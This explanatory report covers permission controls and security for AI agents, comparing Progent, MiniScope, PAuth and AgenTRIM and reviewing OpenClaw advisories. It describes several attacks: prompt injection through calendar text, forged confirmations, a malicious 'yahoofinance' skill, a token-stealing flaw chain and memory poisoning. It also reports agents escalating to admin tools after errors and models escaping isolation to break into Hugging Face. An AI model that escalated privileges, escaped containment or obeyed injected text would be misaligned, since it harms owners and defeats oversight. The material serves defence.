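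*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows why a fixed set of permissions doesn't suit an agent whose tasks vary. If a programmer connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every project the programmer can open. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools in that project. A narrower token would be enough for this task, but the next one might be to fix broken code, which requires permission to write. The user must either give the agent access it doesn't need or keep being interrupted to grant more.

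### Turning a request into rules

Suppose the owner of a more general assistant asks it to "move Thursday's meeting to Friday at 10 and tell the attendees". The calendar has one meeting on Thursday, with Ana and Ben. The agent needs roughly these permissions:

| Tool | What the agent may do with it | Where the details come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar search | Read Thursday's events | The request |
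| Calendar update | Change the time of that one meeting to Friday at 10 | The request and the search result |
| Email | Write to Ana and Ben, with no other recipients and no attachments | The search result |

Software can't complete the last two rows until the agent has read the calendar, and outsiders may have written some of the calendar's text, such as the description in an invitation. The rules therefore depend partly on text that nobody has checked.

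Many agents can't apply rules this specific without modification. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined common toolkits for building agents and found that they limited which tools an agent could call but by default didn't check each call. An agent with permission to send email could therefore send it to anyone.

#### Progent: rules that tighten as the agent learns more

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks both the tool and the details of each call. It could handle the meeting like this:

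1. A language model reads the owner's request and the list of tools, but nothing from outside. It writes the first rules, which let the agent search Thursday's events, change a meeting's time and send email.
2. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. The search returns the meeting and its attendees. The model proposes tighter rules that cover only this meeting and only Ana's and Ben's addresses.
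4. A solver, a program that can prove statements in logic, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If not, they take effect at once. If they would, somebody has to approve them.

A change to the rules is automatic only when the current rules already allow every call that the proposed rules would allow. Christodorescu and colleagues had suggested using rules that software can reason about formally, as Progent's solver does, so that an agent's permissions can change safely while untrusted text is in its context.

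However, the solver can't prove that the remaining permissions are right, only that they haven't grown. Suppose the meeting's description contains a hidden instruction to copy in a stranger, and the model that writes the rules follows it. The rules in step 1 allowed email to anyone, so a new rule that allows email only to Ana, Ben and the stranger is still tighter and takes effect without approval. If the first rules had allowed no email, adding the stranger would have required approval.

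Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks used to test CaMeL, and on ASB, which covers ten other kinds of agent. Without Progent, 39.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB. With it, the rates were 1.0% and 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved hostile tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools.

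These tests simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver stopped nothing. The low rates came from the rules the model wrote and the code that enforced them. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone cut successful attacks to 2.5%. A careful reviewer, who refused unrestricted money transfers and malicious addresses, brought the rate to zero. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

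#### MiniScope: the smallest set of account permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already offer. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope looks up which scopes cover each tool in it. MiniScope treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive, then finds the least sensitive combination that covers the whole plan. It asks the user to approve any of those scopes they haven't already granted, and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

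For the meeting, MiniScope would probably grant one scope for changing calendar events and another for sending email. It wouldn't grant access to the inbox, so the agent couldn't forward the owner's mail. But neither scope would restrict the email to Ana and Ben or the change to one meeting, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop misuse within a scope. MiniScope also calculates the smallest permissions for the agent's plan, which isn't always what the user requested. If an injection adds a step to the plan, the user has to notice the extra scope and refuse it.

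The team tested MiniScope with model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. The tests measured how small the permissions were, how often MiniScope had to ask the user and how much it added to the running time (1–7%), but not how many attacks it stopped. When commercial models chose the scopes instead, they found the smallest set only 70–83% of the time, and open-source models did so 20–34% of the time. These error rates are a good reason to leave the calculation to ordinary code when a service publishes its scopes.

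#### PAuth: each service checks the request for itself

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with PAuth, a design that authorises only the exact operations that a request implies. If the owner asks the agent to email everyone attending Thursday's meeting, the calendar and mail services each receive that request. A language model at each service translates it, once, into a formula for the call that the service should receive. For the mail service, that might be an email to whichever attendees the calendar lists. The calendar service signs its list, so the mail service can detect any name the agent adds. Any call that doesn't match the formula goes to the owner.

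PAuth works well for values that nobody knows in advance. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a bank balance and the balance is $400, it allows a payment of $100 and refuses one of $101. The wording of an email is harder to specify, because the user leaves it to the agent. Each service also has to run a language model, and the calendar and mail services both receive the whole request.

PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its test and blocked all 634 improper calls, which changed a value, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. These were prepared test cases, not a random sample of real use. Even with a random sample, the results would be compatible with PAuth allowing about 0.5% of improper calls and refusing about 3% of legitimate tasks.

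#### AgenTRIM: fewer tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into low-risk ones, which usually only read, and high-risk ones, which change something. An agent searching a calendar can use any low-risk tool. When it proposes to move a meeting, AgenTRIM offers only the update tool, and a second model checks whether the call fits the task so far. If the agent proposes a search and an email together, AgenTRIM delays the email.

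The judge receives a summary of progress but not the agent's reasoning. A model writes that summary partly from tool results, so hostile text in a calendar entry might still influence the judge. In tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded less often with AgenTRIM than with no defence or with any of the benchmark's standard defences. The agent also completed more legitimate work with AgenTRIM than with no defence.

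Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, replace the judge with a fixed condition. When an agent is summarising an email, the tool for sending one stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. In their tests, this stopped injected text from triggering the hidden tools, but the defence failed when the attacker could forge the confirmation. So the words "recipient confirmed" in a calendar description must never count as confirmation.

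### How much useful work the rules cost

| System | What it limits | Effect on attacks | Effect on useful work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | Tools and the details of each call | 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB | Little change, according to its developers |
| MiniScope | OAuth scopes | Not measured | 1–7% more running time, plus permission requests |
| PAuth | Exact operations | Blocked all 634 improper calls | Accepted all 100 tasks |
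| AgenTRIM | Tools at each step, and risky calls | Lower than the benchmark's standard defences | More tasks completed than with no defence |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different tests and models. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful with Progent, while Betser and colleagues, who took their figures from an earlier version of the Progent paper, describe a clear loss of usefulness. Strict control can reduce the number of tasks agents complete, as it did slightly with CaMeL. During an attack, however, a defence can increase the amount of useful work done, because an agent that ignores the attacker's task is more likely to finish the owner's.

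Benchmarks probably understate the downside for everyday requests, because each benchmark task has a definite right answer, while real users often leave out details.

### Too broad and too narrow at once

If the owner had two meetings on Thursday, "Thursday's meeting" could mean either one. "The attendees" might include a mailing list of 400 people or a client whose attendance was optional. A sensible assistant would also check whether Friday at 10 was free, which the permissions in the table above don't allow. A model writing the rules could make permissions both too broad and too narrow for the same request, by letting the agent email the whole mailing list but not check Friday's calendar.

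*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Telling a model to be more cautious wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the model might remove a permission the task needs and keep a sensitive one it doesn't.

Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. For example, the agent could tell Ana and Ben by email or through Slack, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies such choices and notes that MiniScope makes them with a formula, without discussing whether the answer is unique. The owner may prefer one option, perhaps because Ben never reads Slack, but the formula doesn't reflect that preference because it is based on how many tools each scope covers.

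A manipulated request causes a different problem. Progent assumes that the user's request is safe, because the model writes the first rules from it. If the user pastes in a stranger's email and writes "deal with this", the email becomes part of the request and can shape those rules. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues trust the user's intentions but not everything in the prompt.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results might cause Progent to loosen them. Progent's solver now detects when rules are loosened, but it can't identify an initial rule that was too broad.

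Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume the request is clear. They suggest that the agent could restate the task and ask the user to confirm it. This would take one extra message from the owner and would settle which meeting and attendees they meant. Confirmation works less well if the task depends on something the agent hasn't read yet.

Owners can also write permanent rules that no request can override. Progent applies such rules before the ones written for the task, so a rule against emailing anyone outside the company would hold even if the model misread the request. Hand-written rules reduced successful attacks on the ASB benchmark to zero, but writing them required knowing which tools to trust.

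### When the agent chooses a stronger tool than it needs

Even good rules usually leave the agent more than one way to do a task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents choose the least powerful tool that works. In one of its 544 scenarios, an agent has to change the manager listed for one employee. Three of its tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three include one that writes directly to the employee database and one that changes every company directory at once.

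Any of the six tools could complete the task. The ordinary ones sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a service being down for maintenance. The researchers counted a failure whenever an agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but it switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

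Models were most likely to choose tools that gave them administrator rights or skipped a safety check. They were less likely to choose tools that affected more people or records than necessary. One plausible reason is that administrator rights look like a way past an error, while changing extra records doesn't.

Safety training didn't reliably help. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the agent has no reason to refuse a harmless request, such as updating an employee's manager, and the danger is that it will use a more powerful tool than the job needs.

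The researchers then trained models to prefer ordinary tools and to retry after an error. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used too much power fell sharply, to 27.02%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. Instructing models to use the least privilege necessary also helped, though less so after repeated errors.

#### Showing the agent how powerful each tool is

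An agent may choose an over-privileged tool because nobody has told it which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool's description with the tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They also tried Yang and colleagues' instruction, both alone and with the labels.

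In each cell below, the first figure is the share of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The second is the share it completed without using a powerful tool.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% / 18.8% | 19.1% / 21.5% | 9.9% / 39.5% | 2.9% / 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% / 3.9% | 5.7% / 5.7% | 5.0% / 18.8% | 0.9% / 30.7% |
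| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% / 5.5% | 5.5% / 14.2% | 3.9% / 19.9% | 1.7% / 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 50.9% | 2.4% / 52.4% | 1.5% / 68.9% | 0.0% / 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% / 11.9% | 1.1% / 14.7% | 0.7% / 30.0% | 0.9% / 20.0% |

The first figures make the labels look more effective than they were. On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and then used a powerful one. Every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction raised the second figure more, probably because it told the agent to retry.

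Labels in the same format that showed each tool's response time didn't help, so the benefit came from the information about privilege. On two smaller models, the privilege labels kept most of their effect even when 30% of their values were random. They still need to come from a trusted source, because otherwise a hostile tool could label itself harmless.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool but also completed few tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. For an employee database, stopping is much better than forcing the change, though the user still has to finish the job. With labels, the completion rate of the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it started calling tools that didn't exist.

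Neither study included newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which may choose more carefully. The results still support adding labels and an instruction, since both take little effort, but not giving an agent a tool that writes directly to the database and trusting the agent not to use it.

### Damage without an attacker

In the personnel scenario, the user makes an ordinary request, a service goes down for maintenance, and the agent gets around the outage with access it legitimately holds. No attacker is involved, but a mistake by the agent in the database can still damage records that the personnel system would have protected. The scenarios measured tool choice in a simulation, so they don't show how often real agents cause such damage.

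Misunderstandings can have the same effect. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check her email and add events to her calendar, but the agent misreads the request and deletes sensitive messages. As with the misread request to clear Thursday's calendar, rules about senders and outgoing connections wouldn't prevent this.

Different limits would prevent these accidents:

- **Remove the powerful tool.** An agent that can change an employee's manager only through the personnel system can't damage the database directly, however many errors it gets.
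- **Separate changing from deleting.** An agent that adds events to a calendar doesn't need to delete email. MiniScope would leave out a scope for deletion unless the agent's plan called for it.
- **Limit how much one request can change.** A rule that covers one meeting prevents a mistaken search from moving a month of them.
- **Keep a copy the agent can't change.** A backup doesn't prevent the mistake, but it makes the damage temporary. It has to be outside the agent's permissions, or the same mistake could destroy it.

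Asking a person to approve an action helps only if the request makes the mistake visible. A person might approve "update calendar" without thinking but would probably stop at "delete 31 events".

### What an approval covers

Zhu and colleagues describe four ways in which current products ask for permission:

- **Every call.** When a user connects their own tool server to Claude, it shows the tool and the details of each call before running it.
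- **Risky calls only.** OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs low-risk actions automatically and asks about others, such as using the network.
- **Once, at the start.** When a user connects Gmail or Slack to ChatGPT or Claude, they approve a set of permissions and later calls go ahead without asking.
- **Never.** People who build their own agents may have no prompts at all and have to set each application's permissions themselves.

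Approval for a single call can be very precise: if the prompt shows an email's recipients and full text, the owner knows what will happen. "Always allow" is much less precise, because it often covers the tool and not the way the agent is using it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a user who always allows a file search while working on a sales project. The tool can still search the user's home folder, and the permission remains after the user has finished with the project. If one tool both lists and deletes files, permission to use it covers deletion too.

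In the meeting example, "always allow email" would let the agent write to Ana and Ben today and to a stranger next month. The paper's system, Conleash, uses fixed rules to detect when a call exceeds the scope the user approved. Even a precise approval can mislead if part of the material is hidden, as IBM's testers showed with the tagged bug report.

#### Do people read the prompts?

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. People who click without reading might produce such a rate, but so might careful users if most of the requests were reasonable. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. A more useful figure would be how often people approve a harmful request mixed in with ordinary ones.

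People will probably stop paying attention to frequent permission prompts. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Someone who gave an agent ten five-call tasks in a day would see 50 prompts if it asked about each call. Many would contain intermediate values that the user had never thought about. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't realistically check these, so they turn on automatic approval instead. This is plausible, but the 93% figure alone doesn't prove it.

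Prompting users less often is therefore probably better than asking them to concentrate harder. MiniScope stores earlier permissions, and in a simulation of three months of Gmail use it asked for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on how cautious the simulated user was about granting access. Progent prompts the user only when its rules have to expand. Its test with automatic approval suggests that good rules can protect even a careless user from most attacks, leaving the prompts to catch the rest.

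#### Putting a price on extra permissions

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose giving the agent a budget for permissions. The agent starts with a small set, and each extra permission uses part of the budget for as long as the agent holds it. The agent can see how much each one uses, so it can choose a tool that uses less or give up access it no longer needs. Extra permissions expire automatically, and the owner sets a maximum in advance.

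The price depends first on what the permission can do. The suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A multiplier then raises the price as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If the agent already has a fraction φ of that combination, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − φ). If the forbidden combination is the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, an agent with one of them pays 1.5 times the base price, and an agent with two pays three times the base price and can't buy the third property.

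This could reduce interruptions without giving the agent every permission at the start. But it might also block the request to move the meeting. If an outsider wrote the invitation, reading the calendar would expose the agent to both untrusted text and private data, and the software would then stop it from changing the meeting. The authors haven't yet tested how well the idea works, and models may not use a budget sensibly.

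### Dividing the decisions for the assistant

The owner of the general assistant could combine the three approaches:

| Decision | Who makes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the assistant may never do | The owner, once | Delete a calendar or run shell commands |
| Which tools and values a request needs | Software, for each request | Change this meeting and write to its attendees |
| Whether to go beyond those rules | The owner, when it happens | Add a recipient who isn't on the attendee list |
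| Which permitted tool to use | The model | Retry the ordinary tool after an error |

The agent could first ask the owner to confirm one message: "Move 'Budget review' from Thursday at 2 to Friday at 10, and email Ana and Ben." This covers the whole task, and the owner can check it in a few seconds. The software would then apply those values to each call and ask again only if something changed.

OpenClaw's tool policy can't do this by itself because it allows or blocks tools by name. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP servers without changes to the agent's code. If the assistant's calendar and mail tools run on MCP servers, the proxy can check the meeting and the recipients. It can't check tools built into the agent, so the owner would still need to turn off OpenClaw's shell.

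## How far do the limits hold against a determined attacker?

The limits work best against attackers who need something the operator has removed, such as a reachable control panel. They are less effective against attackers who write the content the agent reads, and they can't reliably keep out a skilled team with time to look for new flaws. They can still slow such a team down and leave it less to steal.

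### Five kinds of attacker

An automated scanner tries known flaws and weak logins at every internet address it can find. A stranger who knows the agent's phone number or username can write to the model if the chat adapter lets the message through. Someone who writes an email or a web page doesn't have to pass that check, because the agent fetches the text itself. The supplier of an add-on can put instructions, and sometimes code, inside the agent with the owner's consent. A skilled team can do all of this and also find and combine unreported flaws.

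| Attacker | What stops them | What slows them or limits the harm | What makes no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated scanner | A panel that the internet can't reach | Quick updates and a long random token | Sender allowlists |
| Stranger who messages the agent | An allowlist that compares permanent IDs | A model that resists manipulation | A private control panel |
| Author of an email or web page | Removing a tool or account that the attack needs | A more resistant model, and limits on recipients and sites | Sender allowlists |
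| Supplier of an add-on | Not installing it | A sandbox and narrow accounts | Sender allowlists and a private panel |
| Skilled team using AI | Nothing reliably | All the measures above | Moving the panel to an unusual port |

The second column assumes that the code behind each limit works, which OpenClaw's sender checks often didn't.

An attacker who starts by scanning widely can become more dangerous after finding something valuable. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes a criminal's server that investigators examined in April 2026. Its operator had scanned millions of targets, mostly for one known flaw in software for building websites, and had broken into more than 900 of them. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but the scanning was automatic and failed attempts took little effort. The server's archive held more than 30,000 differently named files of settings and passwords,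 and keys for AI services were the largest category. The operator then sorted the victims and went deeper into those that looked worth the effort, mainly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. The operator used OpenClaw, among other tools, to help run the operation.

An agent with one small mailbox and a model key with a spending limit would probably not have made that shortlist, but the scanner would still have taken the key.

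Some harm involves no outside attacker. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around their isolation during internal tests in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, taking actions "that no human directed". *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* describes a more ordinary accident, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted its user's entire inbox. The user had told it not to delete any email, but the software dropped that instruction when it shortened a long conversation to fit the model's input. A credential without permission to delete email would have blocked the deletion even after the instruction was lost.

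### The add-on that persuaded its user

The supplier of an add-on starts from a stronger position than other outsiders because the owner invites them in. In early 2026, somebody published a skill called "yahoofinance" on ClawHub. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The owner installs the skill, expecting it to look up share prices.
2. OpenClaw adds the skill's instructions to the model's input, where nothing distinguishes them from the owner's own.
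3. The instructions claim that the skill needs an extra program and explain where to get it. The agent passes this on to the owner.
4. The owner, who trusts the agent, downloads the program and runs it. The program is malware, and the skill has no financial functions at all.

The owner ran the program, rather than the agent, so OpenClaw's command filter had nothing to check and a sandbox around the agent would have made no difference. The malware came in versions for Windows and Mac, so the owner of the assistant on the rented server would probably have run it on a laptop, where none of the server's limits apply.

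The skill itself contained only text and links, so a malware scan of its files would have found nothing. Suwansathit and colleagues propose reviewing skills before publication, signing them so that OpenClaw can detect altered files, and labelling their text as third-party. Signing wouldn't have caught this skill, because its publisher wrote the malicious text and could have signed it. Labels would help only if they made the model more cautious. A reviewer who followed the links would have had a better chance of catching it, but according to *Uncovering Security Threats*, as of March 2026 ClawHub did not rigorously check add-ons before publishing them.

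Reading a skill before installing it is sensible, but many readers would have accepted this one because its request looked like an ordinary requirement. It is more useful to treat an agent's request to install a program as suspiciously as the same request in an email from a stranger. A genuine program will be available on its maker's own site.

### What 470 advisories show

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted all the OpenClaw advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the system at fault. They had sorted the first 190 in February.

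| Part of the system | February | April | Share in April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command filter | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools, such as those for files and the browser | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| The machine's operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
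| Connection to the model's provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

A coordinated audit produced 73 of the advisories by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of the month, or 12.5 a day, and the remaining 247 arrived between March and mid-April, at about five a day. An owner who updated once a month would have spent much of that spring running software with dozens of published flaws.

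An operator can also use the table to decide where a barrier is most useful. The gateway had the most advisories (121), and 54 of them were critical or high in severity. Keeping it off the internet therefore puts one obstacle between strangers and the part of OpenClaw with the largest number of known serious flaws.

But the number of advisories doesn't measure the chance of a break-in. OpenClaw passed 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks and attracted many researchers, so a similar product with only ten advisories may be one that nobody has audited. Advisories usually come with a fix, and the table doesn't include flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. Some advisories affect every installation, while others affect only the few people who use an optional plugin.

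Advisory counts can overstate or understate a risk. Programmers repeated one mistake in several chat adapters, which produced several advisories. Only 11 advisories concern text that the model reads, partly because OpenClaw's developers don't usually treat a successful prompt injection as a flaw, even though anyone who can email the owner can attempt one. The table may also omit the "yahoofinance" skill, because the researchers cite a GitHub issue for it, not an advisory.

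### How three lesser flaws gave full control

Three flaws that the developers fixed in February 2026 could together take an attacker from influencing the model to running any command on the machine. Each was only moderate or high in severity:

- The code for outgoing messages accepted any gateway address it received.
- A tool that the model could call did the same, and OpenClaw sent the gateway's token when it connected. An attacker who manipulated the model could therefore collect the token.
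- Anyone logged in to the gateway could rewrite the list of commands that ran without approval.

With the token, the attacker could log in as the owner, approve their own commands and run them. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that each part of the code made an assumption that was reasonable in isolation. The third flaw, for example, came from assuming that a person who may run commands may also change the rules for approving them. No single check saw the whole route from the model's tool call to the command on the machine. (The researchers refer to three advisories but cite only two, because one covers both of the address flaws.)

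Either checking the address in the model's tool or protecting the approval list would have broken this chain. But if developers repair only one flaw, an attacker can still combine the remaining ones with others. CVE-2026-25253, the flaw in the control panel's page, leaked the same token by a different route. If the developers had fixed only the tool, an attacker could have used the panel flaw to get the token and then rewritten the approval list as before.

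Nobody can look for such combinations by hand, because 470 flaws form about 17 million possible sets of three. Most of those sets are harmless, and the flaws weren't all present in the same release, but a developer who fixes flaws one advisory at a time has no reason to look at how they combine.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that every request carry a record of its origin, and that one shared policy check both the origin and the action. OpenClaw already does something similar for messages between sessions, which carry a label showing that another session sent them. A shared policy could have blocked a tool call from the model that sent the gateway's token to an unknown address. It would have helped less once the attacker had the token, because a request with a valid token appears to come from the owner. To limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token, the researchers recommend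 requiring a separate and more trusted way to change the approval rules.

An operator could also have interrupted the chain, without knowing about any of the flaws, by making the gateway listen only on loopback. The attacker had to connect to the gateway to use the stolen token, and a loopback-only gateway is much harder to reach.

### Do more layers help?

The usual answer to imperfect defences is to use several. If an agent has three layers of protection that each stop 90% of attacks, and the layers fail independently, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, of attacks will get through all three.

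If there is also a 5% chance that one flaw defeats all three layers at once, the chance that an attack gets through becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1%. That is about 51 times the 0.1% chance without the shared flaw, even though each layer works as well as before against every other attack. These percentages are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for OpenClaw, but they show that a shared weakness can account for most of the risk.

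They also show which kind of extra layer is worth adding. The fourth layer in this table stops 90% of attacks too:

| Defence | Chance that an attack gets through |
| --- | --- |
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | 5.1% |
| A fourth layer that has the same flaw | 5.0% |
| A fourth layer that doesn't have the flaw | 0.5% |

OpenClaw's sender rules, sandbox configuration and command approvals are all part of the gateway's settings, so someone who takes over the gateway may be able to turn off all three. The hosting company's firewall doesn't depend on the gateway, and neither does a read-only calendar token, because the calendar service blocks that token from deleting events. Adding either is likely to help more than adding another check inside OpenClaw.

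Defences that rely on similar language models can also share a weakness. *Uncovering Security Threats* proposes a theoretical design with four groups of defences. Some of these check whether the agent's plan fits its role, whether a series of harmless steps adds up to an attack, and whether the agent's actions match its reasoning. If a builder used similar models for all three checks, text that fooled one might well fool the others. The design also isolates tools and monitors files and network connections through the operating system, and those measures are less likely to fail for the same reason.

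As with prompt injection, even in the ideal case an attacker is more likely to get through with repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. That figure is most realistic for an attacker who keeps varying the method, which AI has made much easier.

### What AI changed for attackers in 2026

Break-ins that once took days of skilled work can now take hours. In November, the FBI warned about Artex, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out an intrusion from a plain-language goal. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some attackers who used it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* (Morris) describes a case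 from the second quarter of the year in which an attacker who had got into a company's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. Microsoft estimates that AI has cut the time attackers need after the initial break-in to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*).

Attackers can now also turn software updates into attacks more quickly. When a developer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google's researchers found a server on which AI agents did this for popular web applications, then wrote and launched an attack without human involvement. Google's evidence didn't concern agent software, but OpenClaw also publishes its code, so the same method could work on it. Waiting a week to install a security update is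 riskier for an owner than it was in 2025.

Attacks now cost less as well as taking less time. The FBI said Artex lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once. Most of the attackers' copies it analysed used Chinese models, especially the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash family, which showed no noticeable restrictions when a user described the work as security testing. Artex's developer removed the original from GitHub, but other copies and a commercial version remain available. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal keys for AI models, then using those keys to pay for the search for more. A model key in an agent's settings is therefore worth stealing even if the agent's owner has nothing else of value.

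The methods have changed less. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, and added that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Many intrusions don't require a software flaw. *FBI ARTEX Alert* (Todd) emphasises that attackers often get in by exploiting trust that an organisation has already granted, which is a good reason to give an agent fewer credentials.

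AI also appears to be finding new weaknesses. In May, Google reported the first case it knew of in which criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a web-based computer administration tool, which has much the same role as an agent's control panel. The criminals planned to use the exploit widely. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that their own errors probably hindered them, while Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company may have prevented the attack by discovering the plan.

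Zero-day exploits rose to 22 in August from an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Google's figures in Markovic's report, but the figures don't show how many involved AI. On 3 November, British officials said that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This is compatible with the NCSC's later warning, because attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws faster without using many of the new ones.

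The gap may not last. On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours.

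Google's researchers found that attackers' current tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Artex makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, but the FBI warned that it works too fast for defenders to keep up. Google expects later tools to be stealthier.

Automatic limits are more valuable to an agent's owner than warnings. An alarm at 3 a.m. doesn't help much if the attacker finishes by 3:10 and the owner wakes at 7. Withholding a credential from the agent or making its control panel unreachable works just as well at night, and an attacker can't get past either limit by working faster. Command approvals are a mixed case, because a request stays blocked if nobody answers it, but a tired owner may approve it.

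### After a break-in

The most useful way to prepare for a break-in is to give the agent access to little of value. With the narrow accounts described earlier, an intruder who took over the assistant could send the clinic a strange message, but the owner's bank, main mailbox and hosting account would be unaffected.

Limiting what the agent can reach also speeds up recovery, because the owner has fewer credentials to revoke. The DFIR Report advises companies to find out in advance which credentials they can replace in minutes and which would take days, and to practise once a year with a simulated leak. For one person, a page listing each account, where to revoke the agent's access and how long that takes would be enough, as long as it is kept where the agent can't read it. Revoking credentials ends the thief's access but doesn't recover anything already copied. If the agent could read a year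 of mail, the owner has to assume that the thief has copied all of it.

Owners often don't know a break-in has happened. One inexpensive way to find out is to plant a decoy credential, a key that gives access to nothing and sends an alert when anyone tries to use it. No legitimate task requires the key, so an alert is strong evidence that somebody has been through the agent's files. The DFIR Report recommends planting such keys and also routing outgoing traffic through a proxy that logs it. The log can help show what left the machine if the owner stores it off the server.

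Rebuilding the server removes software an intruder installed, but it may not remove everything they left behind. *Uncovering Security Threats* warns that an attacker can get an agent to save a harmful rule in its long-term memory, such as an instruction to run a certain script whenever a particular website comes up. The rule can then take effect weeks later, during an unrelated task. If the owner copies the old memory, skills or scheduled jobs onto the rebuilt server, anything harmful in them comes back too.

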